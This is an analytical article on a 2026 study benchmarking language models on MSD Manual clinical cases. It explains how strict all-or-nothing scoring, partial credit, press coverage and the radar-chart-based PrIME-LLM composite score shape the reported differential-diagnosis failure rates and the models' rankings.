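The models answered in their own words, but the key consists of options to tick, so the evaluators had to decide which options each answer had selected. Rao and colleagues say they used a "deterministic rubric", meaning fixed rules that should give the same result whoever applies them. An answer received full credit only if it explicitly included every correct option and left out every incorrect one. Only one evaluator scored each answer, and different evaluators usually scored the three runs of a case.

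Scoring is easy when a model names only a kidney stone. It is harder when the model writes that a kidney stone is most likely and that diverticulitis is possible but much less likely, because the evaluator has to decide whether the model has selected diverticulitis. The manual's question is which conditions the doctor cannot exclude, so "possible" should arguably count as a yes. A model may also use a broader term than the manual does. For example, "acute coronary syndrome" covers both heart attacks and unstable angina, and an option might name only one of them. Rao and colleagues illustrate the rule for full credit in a supplementary figure, but they do not explain in the main text how evaluators should treat answers like these.

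The models probably saw the manual's options, so they could repeat its wording and leave the evaluator little to interpret. If they didn't see the options, any option a model didn't mention would presumably count as rejected, even if the model would have selected it from a list. A model might also suggest a reasonable diagnosis that the manual doesn't list, leaving the evaluator nothing to match it to. Without the options, the differential questions would be much harder than they look on the manual's website.

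### Raw accuracy and failure rate

Rao and colleagues report two measures. Raw accuracy is the proportion correct for each question, averaged over the three runs. The failure rate is the proportion of questions that a model did not answer fully correctly.

Raw accuracy and failure rate don't add up to 100% here. Peter Attia MD gives an accuracy of around 75% for differential diagnosis, but the failure rate was above 80%. If every answer were simply right or wrong, 75% accuracy would mean a 25% failure rate, so raw accuracy must include credit for partly right answers.

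Each model answered every question three times, and Rao and colleagues do not specify whether one imperfect answer was enough for the question to count as failed. If it was, the share of individual answers that failed would be lower than the published failure rate. Even so, this could not replace partial credit as the explanation. Without partial credit, a model with 75% accuracy could fail at most 75% of the questions, which would happen if it got exactly one of the three answers wrong on each failed question.

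Rao and colleagues do not give the formula for partial credit in the main text. They most likely kept the 2023 rule, which counts each option as a separate decision. Under another common rule, which counts only how many of the correct options a model found, a model could score 100% by selecting every option.

### An invented example

Suppose a patient has sudden chest pain and breathlessness, and the question lists six conditions. According to the answer key, the doctor cannot yet exclude four of them: a heart attack, a tear in the aorta, a clot in the lung and a collapsed lung. The other two, shingles and a broken rib, are wrong answers. The table shows how five possible answers score if each option counts as one decision.

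| Conditions the model selects | Options judged correctly | Raw accuracy | Fully correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, aortic tear, lung clot, collapsed lung | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Heart attack, aortic tear, lung clot | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | No |
| All four correct conditions and a broken rib | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | No |
| All six conditions | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | No |
| Heart attack only | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | No |

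The second answer includes three of the four correct conditions and neither of the wrong ones, but it counts as a failure. The last answer leaves out three dangerous conditions and also counts as a failure, so the failure rate is the same for both. Their raw accuracy differs, but raw accuracy gives the same score to a model that missed a collapsed lung and one that added a broken rib.

Partial credit also affects questions with only one correct answer, such as the final diagnosis in the headache case. A model that picks the wrong disease from a list of six makes two mistakes, selecting a wrong option and leaving out the right one, but it correctly rejects the other four. If the researchers applied the same rule here, that answer would score 0.67, and a model that named the wrong disease a quarter of the time would have a raw accuracy of about 92%.

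Mass General Brigham's press release appears to compare the models' raw accuracy on final diagnosis with their failure rate on differential diagnosis. The models did better on final diagnosis by both measures, but mixing the measures makes the gap look larger than it is.

### How small errors add up

A short calculation shows how a model can judge most options correctly and still fail most questions. If a question has n options and the model judges each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others, then:

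chance of a fully correct answer = pⁿ

If a model has a 75% chance of judging each of six options correctly, independently of the others, its chance of getting all six right is 0.75⁶, or about 18%, so it fails 82% of the time. The study found a similar failure rate for differential diagnosis. With a 95% chance per option, the failure rate is 26%. To get half of the questions fully right, a model would have to judge about 89% of the options correctly.

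Six options is an assumption, because Rao and colleagues do not report in the main text how many options each question had. The failure rate depends heavily on this number. At p = 0.75, a model would fail 68% of questions with four options and 94% of questions with ten.

The formula also assumes that errors on different options are independent, which is probably not quite true. One mistake about a case may lead a model to get several options wrong at once. Its errors would then fall in fewer answers, so more answers would be fully correct than the formula predicts.

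Data from real exams suggest that the formula is roughly right. Kanzow, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum*, applied 41 scoring rules to answers that dental students in Göttingen had already given. The questions most like the MSD Manual's differential questions had five or six statements, and students had to mark each one true or false without knowing how many were true.

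On those questions, the students averaged 0.86 when they received credit for each correct statement and 0.51 when only a fully correct answer counted. If their errors had been independent, the second average would have been 0.47 for questions with five statements and 0.41 for questions with six, so the errors clustered only slightly. The pass mark was 0.60, so Kanzow and colleagues' first average is above it and their second is below it, although both come from the same answers.

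Teachers have not agreed on which rule is better. *Use of Multiple-Choice Items in Summative Examinations*, a survey of German dental schools, found no common method for scoring questions with several correct answers. Some schools gave partial credit and others did not, but none deducted points for wrong answers.

### How language models handle these questions outside medicine

Language models also have trouble with select-all-that-apply questions on other subjects. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models on 1,604 such questions about material including news articles, legal documents and biomedical papers. The best model, OpenAI's o3, gave a fully correct answer only 41.8% of the time. Yet 87.5% of the options it selected were correct, and it selected 81.2% of the correct options.

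Some of the models in the Mass General Brigham study also took this test. Claude 3 Opus got 35.6% of the questions fully right, and DeepSeek R1 got 28.2%. The questions did not involve diagnosing a patient, but Rao and colleagues' definition would give these two models failure rates of 64% and 72%.

Most of the models selected too few options. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because developers mainly train and test models on questions with one correct answer. When they told three models how many answers were correct, the average share of fully correct answers rose from 33% to 54%. The models could apparently identify more of the correct options than they had originally selected, but had trouble determining how many to select. The MSD Manual's differential questions indicate only that more than one answer is allowed.

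Doctors do not know in advance how many diagnoses to keep either, so deciding where to stop is part of making a diagnosis. But the *SATA-BENCH* results suggest that some of the failures in the Mass General Brigham study reflect a general difficulty with questions that have an unknown number of correct answers, as well as any weakness in medical reasoning.

The format alone cannot explain why the models did worst on differential diagnosis, since questions about tests and treatments can also have several correct answers. The differential questions might have had more options, which would raise their failure rate even if the models judged each option equally well. Xu and colleagues also found that models left out more options as the number of correct ones grew. A researcher would need the number of options and correct answers for each question type to find out how much of the gap they explain.

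### How consistent the evaluators were

Two evaluators scored each answer in the 2023 study, but only one did in the 2026 study. Rao and colleagues report no measure of agreement between evaluators in the main text. They also do not mention hiding the models' names from the evaluators, who might have scored a model more generously if they expected it to do well.

Other researchers have taken more precautions with similar tasks. In *Evaluating ChatGPT-4's Accuracy in Identifying Final Diagnoses Within Differential Diagnoses*, two physicians checked whether AI-generated lists contained the right diagnosis, without knowing which system had generated each list. A third physician settled disagreements.

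Evaluators can match diagnoses very reliably. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, two evaluators independently judged whether doctors' diagnoses were the same as those on an AI-generated list. Their kappa was 0.98, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If Rao and colleagues' evaluators did as well, their mistakes would have had little effect on the results. But deciding whether a hedged paragraph has ruled out a diagnosis is usually harder than telling whether two diagnoses are the same.

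Manso García, the Spanish general practitioner, wrote in the Science Media Centre Spain article that having medical students evaluate the answers "introduces a certain degree of subjectivity". The students' limited experience probably matters less than it would without an answer key, because they did not have to decide what was medically correct. They still had to interpret the models' answers, and experienced doctors could disagree about that too.

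Small scoring errors affect the failure rate more than they affect raw accuracy. If an evaluator misread 2% of the options, about 11% of fully correct answers to six-option questions would count as failures (1 − 0.98⁶). The evaluator would much more rarely score a wrong answer as fully correct, because that would require misreading exactly the options the model got wrong.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the evaluators were consistent. Rao and colleagues found that each model's overall accuracy varied little between runs, with a standard error of at most about 2 percentage points. Different people usually scored the three runs, so large differences in strictness should have produced more variation. But the small variation would not reveal a habit that all nine evaluators shared, such as treating "unlikely" as "excluded". Having a second person score even a few hundred of the differential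 answers would have shown how often two evaluators interpreted them differently.

### What strict scoring gets right and what it hides

One good reason not to give partial credit for an incomplete differential is that an answer could leave out a blood clot in the lung and still score 83%, which would make a serious omission look minor.

Succi has also argued that extra diagnoses can do harm. In Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026), he asked whether a model that reached the right final diagnosis had ordered too many tests, or delayed a stroke patient's care by an hour by considering conditions "that should not have been there". A rule that penalized only missed diagnoses would favour a model that listed every possible disease.

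But some of these mistakes are more serious than others. In the invented example, missing the clot could be fatal, while keeping a broken rib on the list would probably lead to little more than another look at the chest X-ray. Each counts as one failure, so the failure rate doesn't show how often the models missed an emergency, which is what a patient or hospital would most want to know.

It also doesn't show whether the models tended to list too few conditions or too many. Listing too few may mean missing something dangerous, and listing too many may cause delays and unnecessary tests. Rao and colleagues claim that models settle on a single answer too early, which implies that the models list too few. To support this claim, the researchers could have reported how many correct options the models left out and how many incorrect ones they added. Their evaluators would already have had to identify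 both to score the answers.

Some descriptions of the result convey the scoring rule better than others. In Healthcare Innovation's *Implications of AI Chatbots Performing Poorly at Differential Diagnosis*, Succi said that the models failed more than 80% of the time "in getting the full list". That is fairly accurate, although he did not mention that an extra condition also counted as a failure. The Mass General Brigham press release is less clear. It says the models failed to produce "an appropriate differential diagnosis", which many readers would take to mean that the lists were useless or unsafe. Some may have been, but others may have differed from the answer key by a single condition.

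Other studies use a much looser test, in which a list passes if it includes the disease the patient turned out to have. The medical website epocrates describes a study in which OpenAI's o1 listed the correct disease in 78.3% of 143 difficult published cases, or 97.9% if near misses also counted. In the Mass General Brigham study, o1 failed more than 80% of the differential questions. These results are compatible, because a list can contain the right disease and still differ from the answer key in some other way. But the two studies used different cases, so the figures do not show exactly how much the scoring rule matters.

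### Whether there is only one right answer

Strict scoring works best when the answer key is beyond dispute. Migraine would have been a debatable option in the headache case. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a real example from the differential question in Merck Manuals' *Weight loss and dizziness in a 29-year-old man*. The question's explanation lists low blood pressure and a fast heartbeat as possible effects of sepsis, but rules it out because the patient's slowly progressing illness and lack of fever "do not suggest" it.

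That reasoning is sensible, and most doctors would probably put sepsis low on the list. But findings that don't suggest a condition don't necessarily exclude it. Some patients with sepsis have no fever, and a cautious doctor might want a blood test before ruling it out. A model that kept sepsis on the list for this reason would fail the question, even if its answers on every other option matched the manual's.

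The manual's headings can add to the confusion. Merck Manuals' *Chest Pain in a 62-yr-old Man* calls this stage the "Essential Differential Diagnosis", which suggests a short list of the most important conditions. But the question asks for every condition the doctor cannot exclude, which could be a much longer list.

Studies of how often doctors agree give mixed results. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* found that two doctors diagnosing the same written psychiatric case chose the same diagnosis only about 55% of the time. Psychiatrists did not agree significantly more often than other doctors.

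Agreement was higher in *Feasibility of Asynchronous and Automated Telemedicine in Otolaryngology*, where four ear, nose and throat specialists reviewed 20 cases. Their kappa was 0.71 for the most likely diagnosis and 0.91 when agreement on a second choice also counted. Doctors may appear to agree more when their lists only have to overlap. The Mass General Brigham study's rule is much stricter, because the model's list has to match the key exactly.

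Neither study asked doctors to judge every condition on a list, so neither shows how doctors would do on the manual's questions. As a rough estimate from the earlier formula, a doctor who agreed with the key on 90% of the options would fail 47% of six-option questions (1 − 0.9⁶).

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) makes a similar point in general terms. It uses a probabilistic model to show that even experts will usually score poorly on a test whose reference answers are uncertain. When the uncertainty is high enough, an expert may do no better than someone answering at random. The manual's questions are probably not that uncertain, since many of the options are presumably clear-cut. But under strict scoring, one debatable option makes the whole question unreliable.

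One solution is to record where experts disagree. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) gives the example of specialists who classify bone marrow cells and sometimes disagree enough to change the diagnosis. It argues that researchers should treat such disagreement as useful information instead of hiding it behind a majority vote. For the MSD Manual's cases, researchers could ask a group of doctors to answer the differential questions separately. A model would then lose a lot of credit for leaving out a condition that every doctor kept, but little or none for its decision on a condition that divided them.

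## What the models scored at each stage

On both of the study's measures, the models scored lowest on differential diagnosis and generally highest on final diagnosis. With partial credit, the gap averaged about 21 percentage points. Without partial credit, it was more than 40 points for every model. The study's headline figures, 90% correct on final diagnosis and 80% failed on differential diagnosis, differ by about 70 points, but they probably come from different measures.

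### Results by type of question

According to HealthDay (2026), a medical news service summarizing the paper's abstract, failure rates exceeded 0.80 for differential diagnosis in all the models and were below 0.40 for final diagnosis. In the body of the paper, Rao and colleagues describe the differential rates slightly more cautiously, as "often exceeding 0.80". Both statements can be true if every model's overall rate was above 0.80 but some rates for particular patient groups, which the researchers also charted, were lower.

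If each of the 29 cases has one differential question, a failure rate above 80% means even the best model got fewer than six differentials fully right. If each also has one final diagnosis question, the weakest model got more than 17 final diagnoses right.

The Week's *Are AI chatbots giving you the wrong diagnosis?* (2026) puts some of the failure rates on differential diagnosis at 90–100%. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbots miss initial diagnoses 80% of the time* reports a 100% failure rate only for some models in certain scenarios, and a 9% failure rate on final diagnosis for the best models.

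Rao and colleagues do not state accuracy by question type in the text of their paper. The accuracy figures in this table come from the review at Peter Attia MD, whose author probably read them off the paper's charts, so they are approximate. The third column shows how far each type's average accuracy was above or below the average for diagnostic testing.

| Type of question | Accuracy with partial credit | Difference from diagnostic testing | Failure rate |
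|---|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | About 75% | −8 points | Above 80% |
| Diagnostic testing | Not stated | – | In between |
| Management | About 85–95% | +5 points | In between |
| Miscellaneous | Not stated | +8 points | In between |
| Final diagnosis | About 85–95% | +13 points | Below 40% |

The 75% figure can be roughly compared with ChatGPT's 2023 scores of 60.3% on differential diagnosis and 76.9% on final diagnosis, which also include partial credit. By that comparison, differential diagnosis has improved by about 15 points and final diagnosis by 8 to 18. The cases were not all the same and the rule for partial credit may have changed, so the exact numbers don't mean much. But they fit poorly with Succi's remark to Medical Economics that there had not been "a lot of performance improvement in differential diagnosis" in three years. The models seem to have improved at both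 tasks, though they still score lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis.

### How much the type of question mattered

The differences in the table's third column come from a regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with a result when the others stay the same. Rao and colleagues included the type of question, the patient's age and sex, and whether the model was a reasoning model. They also adjusted for some questions or cases being harder than others, though their wording doesn't make clear which. They compared each type of question with a reference group, which must be diagnostic testing because it is the only type without its own result.

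The regression coefficient for final diagnosis is 0.13. Accuracy runs from 0 to 1, so models scored on average 13 percentage points higher on final diagnosis questions than on diagnostic testing questions, after adjusting for the other factors. The coefficient does not show why the scores differ, or how much more often models got the whole answer right, since accuracy includes partial credit.

To compare two types when neither is the reference group, a reader has to subtract one coefficient from the other. For final and differential diagnosis:

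0.13 − (−0.08) = 0.21

The average gap was therefore 21 points. If the models scored 75% on differential diagnosis, the coefficients imply about 83% on diagnostic testing, 88% on management, 91% on miscellaneous questions and 96% on final diagnosis. These estimates agree fairly well with the ranges in the table and with the models' overall scores of 81% to 90%.

Scores depended more on the question than on the model. The best and worst models were only about 9 points apart in overall accuracy, and reasoning models were associated with a 4-point gain.

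The pattern was also fairly consistent across models. Rao and colleagues name 17 models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, that did significantly better on final diagnosis than on diagnostic testing. The difference was 12 points for GPT-4o, 15 for DeepSeek V3 and 16 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 5 points lower on differential diagnosis than on diagnostic testing, less than the average drop of 8.

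The researchers' 95% confidence interval for that average drop is narrow, at 6 to 9 points, but all 21 models answered the same questions, and only about 29 of those concerned differential diagnosis. If the average score varied between differential questions with a standard deviation of 15 points, the choice of those 29 questions would add a margin of error of about 5 points in either direction. A new set of cases could then easily produce a drop of 4 points or 12. The 21-point gap between differential and final diagnosis is large enough that it would probably still appear with different cases, though its size might change.

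### How the 80% and 90% figures came to be paired

Most readers of Mass General Brigham's press release would assume that "failed" is the opposite of "correct" and conclude that every model got over 90% of the final diagnoses right but under 20% of the differential diagnoses.

The 80% figure uses strict scoring. The 90% figure could use it only if every model failed fewer than 10% of the final diagnosis questions, and some appear to have failed more. The best models had a failure rate of 9%, according to Becker's Hospital Review, and the abstract reports only that the others were below 40%. *AI fails at primary patient diagnosis more than 80% of the time* (Iraola Iribarren, 2026), a Euronews article, reports success rates on final diagnosis of around 60% to over 90%, depending on the model, which is the range strict scoring would be expected to produce.

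With partial credit, the claim that all the models exceeded 90% is much more plausible. If a wrong answer still earns two-thirds of the credit, as it would on a question with six options and one correct answer, a model's accuracy on final diagnosis is:

accuracy = 1 − (failure rate ÷ 3)

Under these assumptions, a failure rate of 40% corresponds to an accuracy of 87%, and a failure rate of 9% to 97%. This is close to the 85–95% range that Peter Attia MD gives. Every model would exceed 90% if none failed more than 30% of the questions. The release's 90% figure therefore probably includes partial credit, although Mass General Brigham does not say so.

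A fair comparison of the two stages uses the same measure for both. With partial credit, the models scored about 75% on differential diagnosis and roughly 85–95% on final diagnosis. With strict scoring, which counts only fully correct answers, they got less than 20% of the differential questions right and more than 60% of the final diagnosis questions. For a model that failed only 9% of the final diagnosis questions, the gap under strict scoring is more than 70 points, so the press release's contrast is about right for the best models but exaggerates the gap for the weakest.

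Someone defending the models could mix the measures the other way round, reporting that the models were 75% accurate on differential diagnosis and that the weakest got only about 60% of final diagnoses right. Each number would be defensible, but together they would make differential diagnosis look easier than final diagnosis.

Part of the gap in partial-credit scores may come from the question format. Under the same assumptions as before, a model that picked one of six diseases at random would average 72% on final diagnosis, while one that tossed coins on a differential question would average 50%. Even allowing for guessing, the models did better on final diagnosis. Their 75% on differential diagnosis is halfway from the guessing score to a perfect one, while their 96% on final diagnosis is more than four-fifths of the way.

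Succi himself paired the two results when Medical Economics asked what had surprised him, naming the gap between "the failure rate on differential diagnosis and the performance on final diagnosis". The same article presents the gap between the 80% and 90% figures as a finding in itself, and attributes to the researchers the view that this gap separates a search engine from a clinician. Fierce Healthcare also repeated both figures without mentioning that an answer could be mostly right and still count as a failure.

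### From the paper to the headlines

The press release described the failures more loosely than the paper did, referring to an "appropriate" differential diagnosis. Many news articles were even less precise, reporting a wrong diagnosis instead of an inaccurate list of possible diagnoses.

The first sentence of a Becker's Hospital Review article correctly says that the chatbots failed to generate an accurate list of possible diagnoses, but the headline says that they "miss initial diagnoses". Missing a diagnosis normally means overlooking the patient's disease, which the study's failure rate does not measure.

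The headline of Iraola Iribarren's article refers to "primary patient diagnosis". She presumably means the first stage of diagnosis, and she later explains what a differential diagnosis is. But doctors often use "primary diagnosis" for the main condition causing a patient's illness, which is closer to what the study calls the final diagnosis. A doctor who read only the headline could misunderstand which task the models did poorly on.

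The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) shortened the finding further, saying the AIs "got it wrong 80% of the time". Its example is telling a chatbot about a 30-year-old woman with abdominal pain and asking what to do. This omits the history and examination findings that the models received first, which makes the task sound much more like a patient questioning a chatbot at home than it was.

The most misleading version may be the AI-generated summary in the OECD incident monitor's *AI Chatbots Frequently Misdiagnose Medical Cases, Study Finds* (2026). It describes incorrect diagnoses "in over 80% of cases" when the models had incomplete information, and error rates that remained high even with full data. The second statement fits a failure rate of up to 40%, but not the press release's claim that every model was right more than 90% of the time.

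The Week warns of a "50% error risk" in its full headline, but Rao and colleagues do not give that figure in their text. The article itself reports the 80% and 40% failure rates and quotes the researchers at some length on the study's main limitations.

### Questions with images

Some of the MSD Manual's questions include a chest X-ray, CT scan or heart tracing. Rao and colleagues compared the accuracy of the 18 models that could interpret images on these questions with their accuracy on text-only questions. Seven did significantly better on the image questions:

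| Model | Advantage on image questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.09 |
| GPT-o3-Mini | 0.08 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.07 |
| Grok 4 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.06 |

The other 11 showed no significant difference. The researchers also describe GPT-4.5's advantage as nearly 5 points, but 0.10 would be 10 points. Their confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.14 suggests that 10 is correct.

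Seven of the 18 models scored significantly higher on questions with images. Mass General Brigham's press release says that most of the models became more accurate when they received laboratory results and imaging in addition to text, and HealthDay also reports that most models improved with images. Perhaps most of the models did score slightly higher on image questions, but the difference was too small to be significant in the other 11. The comparison did not test the effect of laboratory results, which the models received as text. Rao and colleagues call the gains from images "limited and inconsistent".

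Even the seven significant results are weaker evidence than they seem. With 18 comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, about one would appear significant by chance alone. A standard correction for the number of comparisons would leave only three significant results, those for GPT-4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. The models also answered the same image questions, so if those were easy, several models would show an advantage at once.

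They may have been easier. Most differential questions are probably text-only, because they come before the test results, and their low scores would pull down the average for text questions. But differential questions make up only about a ninth of all questions, so this would explain only one or two of the 6 to 10 points of difference.

The two groups contain different questions, so the comparison does not show that seeing an image helped a model. To test whether images helped, the researchers could have asked the same questions with and without the images, or replaced each image with a radiologist's written description.

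### Patients' age and sex

Neither the patient's age nor sex significantly predicted accuracy in the regression, and Rao and colleagues found no consistent differences in failure rate between male and female patients. However, failure rates were highest for young adult and middle-aged patients, especially on differential diagnosis and management. Children's cases had lower failure rates, except on differential diagnosis.

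These findings don't necessarily contradict each other. The regression uses accuracy with partial credit and adjusts for question type, whereas the failure rates by age are simple proportions under strict scoring. The regression could also have missed a peak in the middle of the age range if the researchers entered age as a number, because it would then mainly have detected a steady rise or fall with age.

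The small number of patients is a more important problem. Probably no more than three of the 29 are children. If three are, the other 26 would average about nine in each of three adult age groups. One more failed differential question would then raise a model's failure rate by about 11 points in an adult group and 33 points among the children. Three imperfect answers would bring the failure rate for children to 100%, so the small groups may explain some of the highest rates in the news reports.

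The effect of age is also hard to separate from the effect of disease. If the researchers reused the difficult headache case, it probably counts towards the failure rate for young adults, because the woman is 31. This would not show that models diagnose young adults less accurately, because a 60-year-old with the same symptoms and tumour might be just as difficult to diagnose.

2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty*, a summary for doctors, gives this result too much weight. One of its two main points is that the models performed poorly in "managing young adult patients", as if the study had found a general weakness with that age group. Further down, the summary more carefully reports higher failure rates in cases involving young adult and middle-aged patients.

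The lack of a clear difference between the sexes is only weak evidence that the models treat men and women alike, because the male and female patients have different illnesses. A model might do worse with women but score just as well on their cases because those cases are easier. Researchers usually test for this kind of bias by changing only the patient's sex or age in an otherwise identical case. That would work for a kidney stone, but not for some of the manual's other cases, such as those about pregnancy or testicular pain.

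### Cases that were hard for every model

Some cases were difficult for all five companies' models, and others were easier. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign of broad limitations in reasoning rather than gaps in particular areas. They do not identify the difficult cases in their main text, so it is hard to tell whether those cases share a disease, a type of symptom or a style of question.

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may well share weaknesses. But a question with many options or a debatable answer key would also be hard for every model under strict scoring.

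The researchers could start to distinguish these explanations using data they already have. For each difficult case, they could publish the options on which most models disagreed with the manual and ask a few doctors who had not seen the answers to judge the same options. If the doctors agreed with the manual, the case would be good evidence of a weakness the models share. If they agreed with the models, the case's failure rate would mainly reflect the answer key.

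## The PrIME-LLM score and the ranking of models

Rao and colleagues ranked the models by their PrIME-LLM score (Proportional Index of Medical Evaluation for LLMs), which combines the five domain accuracies into one number from 0 to 1. The models scored between 0.64 and 0.78.

The researchers justify the score by arguing that a doctor has to be competent at every stage of a visit. If a model chose treatments well but overlooked possible diagnoses, an average could hide that weakness. They therefore wanted a measure that would "penalize uneven performance and highlight balanced competence". Succi suggests in Mass General Brigham's press release that AI developers and hospital leaders could use the score to assess new models.

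The score also gives each domain the same weight, however many questions it has. Differential diagnosis probably makes up about a ninth of the questions but counts for a fifth of the score. Rao and colleagues justify the equal weights by saying that each domain is necessary to the clinical workflow. That argument is harder to defend for the miscellaneous questions, which test general knowledge but also count for a fifth.

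### From a radar chart to a number

The PrIME-LLM score comes from a radar chart with five spokes, one for each domain, spaced 72 degrees apart. A point on each spoke shows the model's accuracy in that domain, from 0 at the centre to 1 at the outer end, and lines between neighbouring points form a five-sided shape. The score is the area of this shape divided by the area for a model with perfect accuracy in every domain.

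Lines from the centre to the five points divide the shape into triangles. If two neighbouring accuracies are a and b, the triangle between them has this area:

area = ½ × a × b × sin 72°

For a perfect model, a and b are both 1, so each triangle has an area of ½ × sin 72°. That factor appears in every triangle of both shapes and cancels out in the division. If the accuracies, in order around the chart, are a, b, c, d and e, what remains is:

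PrIME-LLM score = (ab + bc + cd + de + ea) ÷ 5

The score is therefore the average of the five products of neighbouring accuracies. Borkowski, Wiliński and colleagues derive the same formula for a chart with any number of spokes in *Mathematical Analysis of Synthetic Measures Based on Radar Charts* (2020). The table shows the scores of four invented models.

| Accuracies in order around the chart | Average accuracy | PrIME-LLM score |
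|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

When all five accuracies are equal, the score is the accuracy squared. A model that is right 80% of the time in every domain therefore gets 0.64. Someone who reads 0.64 as the percentage of correct answers, or as a sign of uneven performance, will underestimate the model.

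### How much the score rewards balance

The last three models in the table have the same average accuracy. The model with two domains at 0.5 scores higher than the 0.8 model when the two weak domains are next to each other, and lower when they are apart. With equal averages, a score that rewards balance should put the 0.8 model first in both cases.

A little algebra shows why. If m is a model's average accuracy across the five domains, the formula can also take this form:

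PrIME-LLM score = m² + average product of neighbouring deviations

A deviation is a domain's accuracy minus m. For the third model in the table, the deviations are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, −0.3 and −0.3. Two neighbouring weak domains give a positive product (−0.3 × −0.3 = 0.09), which raises the score, while a weak domain next to a strong one gives a negative product, which lowers the score. Uneven performance therefore lowers a model's score only when its strong and weak domains alternate enough.

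A single weak domain always lowers the score, but not by much. Peter Attia MD gives the example of a model with an accuracy of 50% in one domain and an average of 85%, and says the gap would lower its PrIME-LLM score. The other four domains would have to average about 94%. If those four are equal, the score is 0.715, less than 0.01 below the 0.723 that a model with 85% in every domain would get. Nearly all of the drop from 0.85 to 0.715 comes from the squaring, which affects every model.

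The models in the study were less uneven than that. Their estimated average accuracies were roughly 0.75, 0.83, 0.96, 0.88 and 0.91, in the order Rao and colleagues list the domains. The mean of these is 0.866, and its square is 0.750. If the spokes follow the same order, the PrIME-LLM score is 0.749, so the imbalance the score was supposed to expose lowers it by only about a twentieth of a percentage point.

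The score also gives developers no particular reason to work on a model's weakest domain, because the value of an improvement depends on the accuracies in the two adjacent domains. With the same five averages, 10 more points on differential diagnosis would raise the score by about 3.5 points, and 10 more on management would raise it by about 3.7.

Poor results on differential diagnosis lower the composite, as Peter Attia MD says, but they would also lower a simple average of the five domains. The researchers could draw attention to a weak domain by reporting each model's lowest domain accuracy beside its average. They could also use the geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product of the five accuracies. It would give both uneven models in the table 0.76 and the balanced one 0.80, regardless of the order of the domains.

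### Why the order of the spokes matters

The two uneven models in the table have the same five accuracies in a different order. The medical process suggests an order for four of the domains, but the miscellaneous questions could go anywhere on the chart, and reordering the domains doesn't change a model's ability.

Critics of radar charts have made this objection for years. Feldman, in *Filled Radar Charts Should not be Used to Compare Social Indicators*, points out that moving the measures to different spokes can reverse a ranking. That happens in the table, where the balanced model ranks below the uneven one in one arrangement and above it in the other. Some researchers still use the area as a composite measure, and *More Issues with the Use of Radar Plots for Constructing Composite Indicators* (2026) argues against a recent article in the same journal that did so. The comment grants that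 the author seemed to know about the limitations, but says he underestimated how serious they were.

Five spokes have 12 possible arrangements, not counting rotations and mirror images. Borkowski and colleagues conclude that a measure based on one arrangement is suitable only in special situations, partly because its value depends on the order of the spokes and partly because it can be zero for objects that have some strengths. For example, a model with perfect accuracy in two domains and zero in the others would score 0.2 if those two were next to each other and 0 if they were not.

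One of their remedies is to take the square root of the area ratio for every possible order of the domains and average the results. The square root undoes the squaring, so a model with 0.8 in every domain would get 0.8. The model with two domains at 0.5 would get 0.79 regardless of their order. This version rewards balance slightly and is easier to compare with ordinary accuracy.

*OrigamiPlot* (Lu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) describes software that offers another way to draw the chart. It adds an extra spoke between each pair of neighbouring main spokes and marks a point on every extra spoke at the same fixed distance from the centre. Each accuracy then forms triangles only with these fixed points, so no two accuracies are multiplied together and their order no longer affects the area. But the area is then proportional to the sum of the accuracies, so it is equivalent to an ordinary average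 and doesn't reward balance.

The order of the domains probably made little difference to the Mass General Brigham results. With the average accuracies given above, the 12 possible arrangements produce scores between 0.746 and 0.751. A difference of 0.005 could swap two models that are almost tied, but it could not move a model from the bottom of the list to the top. The order would matter more in a benchmark with larger differences between domains, and Rao and colleagues recommend the method for any clinical benchmark with several tasks. The order has no effect with three tasks, because every spoke is next to every other, but it does with four or more.

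### Why the scores are more spread out than accuracy

Rao and colleagues present the wider spread of PrIME-LLM scores as an advantage. Overall accuracy ranged only from 0.81 to 0.90, while PrIME-LLM scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78. The researchers conclude that raw accuracy "obscures important differences in multidimensional reasoning".

Squaring alone would produce most of this gap. The squares of 0.81 and 0.90 are 0.66 and 0.81, which are 15 points apart. The reported scores are slightly lower than these squares, which may be partly because overall accuracy weights the five domains differently from a simple average.

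Squaring widens the gaps between models' scores, but it doesn't make the models easier to tell apart, because it also widens random variation by the same factor. Near an accuracy of 0.85, squaring multiplies small differences by about 1.7 (2 × 0.85). Two models that are 2 points apart in accuracy end up about 3.4 points apart, and a 1-point margin of error grows to about 1.7 points, so the difference is still twice the margin.

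The two measures also rank the models almost identically. Rao and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between them, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. With 21 models, a typical model's rank would change by about one place. This correlation is evidence against the claim about hidden differences, although they cite it in the same sentence as that claim. If the score had penalized many models that were strong overall but badly unbalanced, the rankings would have differed more.

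The separate accuracy for each domain reveals the weakness in differential diagnosis. The radar chart also shows it, as a dent on one side of the shape, but the PrIME-LLM score does not, because it reduces the shape to its area. Two models with a score of 0.70 could have different weak points, and a hospital would need to know what they are.

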